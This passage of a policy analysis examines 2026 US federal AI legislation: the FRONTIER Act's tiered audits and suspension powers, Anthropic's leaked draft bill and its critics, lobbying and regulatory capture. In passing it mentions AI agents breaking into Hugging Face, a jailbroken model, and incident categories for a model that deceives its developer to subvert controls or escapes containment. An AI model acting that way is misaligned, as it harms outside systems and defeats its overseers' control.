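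That last worry is reasonable, because "building" and "using" a model overlap. Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm. A developer might comply by filtering conversations, which concerns use, or by retraining the model, which concerns development. Its lawyers could then argue that the state law really regulates development.

### The FRONTIER Act

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into eleven bills. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

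The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and have its compliance audited yearly. Developers in the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must have an *independent verification organisation* continuously judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

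Judging whether mitigation is adequate is much harder than checking compliance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would have to decide, for example, whether faster drug discovery is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, and two honest auditors could easily disagree. But this standard does close SB 53's loophole for weak promises.

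The bill would give a new under secretary in the Commerce Department the power to license these organisations. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified were inadequately protected, but not if it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, so auditors would have a reason to put problems in writing.

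The Commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same thresholds as in SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90. Each order would have to include reasons, and the developer could demand a quick hearing.

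Preemption narrowed from covering everything about development to covering new duties on catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reporting. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover these areas, and the summary lists both laws as targets.

Safety groups were far happier with this version. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of quotations from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The office chose the quotations, so they aren't a fair sample of opinion, but several of the people quoted had criticised the June draft. AVERI, a research institute that supports compulsory audits, still wanted federal replacements to be ready before state laws lapsed. The bill gives developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If preemption began at once, a company could spend most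 of that year with no state or federal duty to have one.

The praise left out a change that helped some developers. Under the June draft, a company with $1 billion in annual revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI would have needed an audit every six months by a licensed auditor, who would also judge whether its framework was good enough. Under the July bill, the same company falls in the middle tier and needs only a yearly check that it follows its own framework. The revision may simply reflect a shortage of qualified auditors, but knowing who requested it would help show whether industry influenced the bill.

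Another gap is that the two upper tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a year on training but sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models were.

### Anthropic's own bill

In June Anthropic (2026) had published a policy framework that would have covered that laboratory, because a developer could qualify by meeting either a revenue test or a spending test. Its computing threshold was 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic said Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal regime met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework.

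On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly circulating its own draft bill among members of Congress, and the company confirmed it the same day. By 20 October Anthropic, long seen as the developer promoting safety, was on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

Much of the draft resembled existing proposals. Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish safety frameworks and reports, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess each developer. Developers could pay evaluators directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington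 halts dangerous AI*.

The argument was mainly about what happened after the evaluation. The Commerce Department couldn't halt a model itself, even if it agreed with the evaluator. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm above the limits in SB 53, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

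#### The critics

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the responses within a day or so. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he objected that Anthropic was offering less than the FRONTIER Act and asking for more preemption in return.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made the most detailed complaint about Anthropic's draft bill. To block a model, officials would have to show a judge that no alternative could prevent a catastrophe, and the judge wouldn't defer to their findings. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a shutdown would do to the developer, but the draft listed nothing to weigh against it. The draft also appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. Calvin concluded that courts might find it harder to block a dangerous model under the bill than under existing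 law. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed.

If Calvin has read the draft correctly, this is a powerful objection, because a safety law should at least be better than no law. The numbers also look odd when the danger is certain, since a model sure to cause $900 million of damage tomorrow would fall below the $1 billion limit. But the FRONTIER Act, which many of the critics preferred, uses the same figures, so this part of the complaint applies to it too.

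Alex Bores, the RAISE Act sponsor whom Leading the Future had campaigned against, said that by Anthropic's own June standard, the draft shouldn't override state laws at all. He said the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than state law.

Bullock was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors continuous employment and better access to information. But he was surprised that the government wouldn't license auditors. He argued that without licences, they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome inspection.

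#### The company's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a long post. He said congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces the post with objections.

He made some concessions on preemption, saying Anthropic would rewrite the language to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. He defended the role of the courts, comparing it to how officials deal with urgent workplace dangers, but accepted that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The casualty and damage limits came from California law, and he said it was probably time to reconsider them. He also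 pointed out that the draft let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally and required a report when a model escaped containment and got into outside systems.

Mowshowitz welcomed the internal-use provision but little else. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it will settle for. If Anthropic opens with a compromise and opponents of regulation open with nothing, the result will probably fall between the two.

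The draft has two plausible explanations. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its sales, as Mowshowitz suspected, or it may have feared giving more power to an administration that had already blacklisted it and switched off its models. Bullock noted that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two areas, rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, and that these were also the powers a president could most easily turn against a company he disliked. Either motive could have led Anthropic to write the same text, so the motive can't be inferred from the text alone.

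#### Would it have stopped another Fable 5?

The draft is easier to judge when compared with the shutdown of June 2026. Suppose officials again hear on a Thursday that someone has jailbroken a powerful model.

| | What happened in June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model? | The Commerce secretary | The Commerce secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
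| What must officials show? | Lutnick's letter gave no explanation | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same, and that nothing else would prevent it |
| Can the developer respond first? | Anthropic says it had 90 minutes | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent | Probably, in court |

A single provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have authorized the 18-day shutdown in June. But officials would have had to explain why a jailbreak that found software flaws threatened 50 lives, and Anthropic could have challenged that explanation at a hearing.

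Neither bill would clearly stop officials from using the method Lutnick used. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would leave export controls in place. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model *because of imminent catastrophic risk*, so an official could still cite another reason, such as keeping the model from foreigners. A company worried about arbitrary shutdowns would have done better to ask for limits on export controls.

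### What the companies asked for and what the bills said

This table sets Anthropic's requests beside the main bill in Congress.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Aimed at the most powerful models |
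| Audits | Regular review by at least one independent evaluator | Yearly compliance audit; continuous assessment of the largest developers | Periodic review by an evaluator the developer can pay |
| Who accredits auditors? | Government should explore licensing | Commerce Department licenses assessors of the largest developers | They register with the Commerce Department; no licence |
| Preemption | Narrow, and only if the federal law is strong | New state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | State rules in the same three areas, and apparently state power to suspend models |
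| Liability | Following federal rules gives no immunity from state claims | Leaves generally applicable laws in place | State common-law liability survives, according to Anthropic |

The first column is the strictest in several respects, so Anthropic's public request was tougher than what it later gave legislators. The June framework had listed options for stopping dangerous models, including temporary shutdowns that would lapse unless a court upheld them and a rule that officials must go to court first. The October draft requires officials to go to court first, which protects developers more.

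OpenAI's requests have moved the other way. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield companies from state laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. By June 2026 it had published a blueprint for a federal framework, and in September it called for mandatory national rules. The blueprint's main requirements are tests for severe risks, transparency reports that are comparable across companies, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate", which would presumably tie government contracts to compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements rely on methods that don't exist yet. Until someone writes a test, a duty to pass it doesn't constrain a company, and the people best placed to write the tests work for the developers.

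Both companies also backed two California bills about auditors. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. A register is fairly harmless, since it mainly identifies the auditors. The legal protection is more troubling, because even a certificate from a lenient certifier would limit what a developer's victims could claim. In its June framework, Anthropic rejects that kind of protection at the federal level.

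The industry's two fiercest competitors support the same auditing bills, which could mean the bills are sensible. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, noted in September that both the large developers and their safety critics supported disclosure and third-party audits. But when both rivals support a bill, neither has a reason to complain about weak details. The details to watch are who picks the auditor, who pays it and who can revoke its licence.

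### Measuring influence

Researchers have found it difficult to measure companies' influence on legislation. One method is to check whether a bill repeats a company's wording, which may mean the company wrote it, but matching text can also come from a shared source. For example, Anthropic's June framework and the FRONTIER Act use almost identical language for one kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls "outside the context of an evaluation". Both took the wording from SB 53, but a computer search for copied phrases would flag the match as Anthropic's influence. To trace the phrase further, a researcher would need to know who proposed it to California's legislators.

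Obernolte and Trahan unintentionally created a better opportunity to trace who shaped a bill. They published the June draft, invited comments by email, and introduced a revised bill seven weeks later. If Congress released the comments, a researcher could list every change, see who, if anyone, had asked for it, and count the requests that Obernolte and Trahan ignored. That would reveal more than the study of federal comments by Tran and colleagues, which measured how much evidence companies cited but not whether they got what they asked for. The comparison would still miss private meetings. It would also be hard to explain a change that both a company and a campaign group had requested, or one prompted by news such as the attack on Hugging Face, which happened in the middle of those seven weeks.

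The industry's own numbers need at least as much care. The CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute. If they slow it half as much as he assumes, and the revenue falls in proportion, the estimate drops by about $280 billion.

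### Applying the test for capture

Carpenter and Moss's test requires a defensible account of the public interest, a shift of policy away from it, and proof that the industry intended and caused the shift. Anthropic's draft bill is a good test case because writing a bill gives a company about as much influence over the text as it can have.

The public interest here is probably a government that can stop a dangerous model in time but can't bully the company that made it. Calvin thinks the draft wouldn't let the government stop a dangerous model in time, and Bullock can see why someone might worry that it would let the government bully companies, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the draft would harm the public. The third part is half met, because Anthropic plainly acted but its purpose is disputed. The second part isn't met at all, because Congress didn't adopt the draft. A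 month later, Trahan moved the leading House bill away from what Anthropic had proposed on preemption. So far, Anthropic's attempt at influence has gone badly, partly because somebody leaked it.

The companies that supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws lost. Policy didn't change, so there was no capture, and one large developer had campaigned against the ban. But the defeat is weaker evidence against capture than it seems, because Trump's December order pursued much the same aim without Congress. Much of the technology industry welcomed the order. Calling it capture would require evidence that companies had asked for it and that Trump wouldn't have issued it otherwise. He had wanted the ban himself and may have needed no persuading.

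### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, though some may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than audits of AI developers.

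The election groups on both sides had supported candidates from both parties, so the Democrats' victory doesn't show which side's spending was effective. Meta put $65 million into politics and then took back $25 million, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer, quoted by thezvi.

On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that her rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

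Floor preemption removes much of what the industry hoped to get from a federal law. A company that must already comply with California's and New York's rules gains little from a federal law that replaces neither. Floor preemption also creates a new dispute over what "more protective" means. If a state requires incident reports within 72 hours, and the federal law allows 15 days but requires more detail, someone will have to decide which protects people better.

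Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, said on 1 December that the industry wanted a consistent national approach and that preemption "for its own sake" wasn't the objective. He also asked what an AI audit would measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Butler, on the same panel, thought Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Schruers and Butler might both accept a federal law as strict as California's and New York's combined, because it would be uniform in practice without overriding any state's law.

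Members of Congress have made many rival proposals. Senate Republican leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. An older bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to disclose information about their systems to the government, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and the Republican Celeste Maloy have released an outline of another. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether federal rules should override state ones.

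None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. In the new Senate, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoes a bill, they will need 11 Republican senators and, if every member votes, about 31 House Republicans to override him. Fiefia and Butler doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill in Utah.
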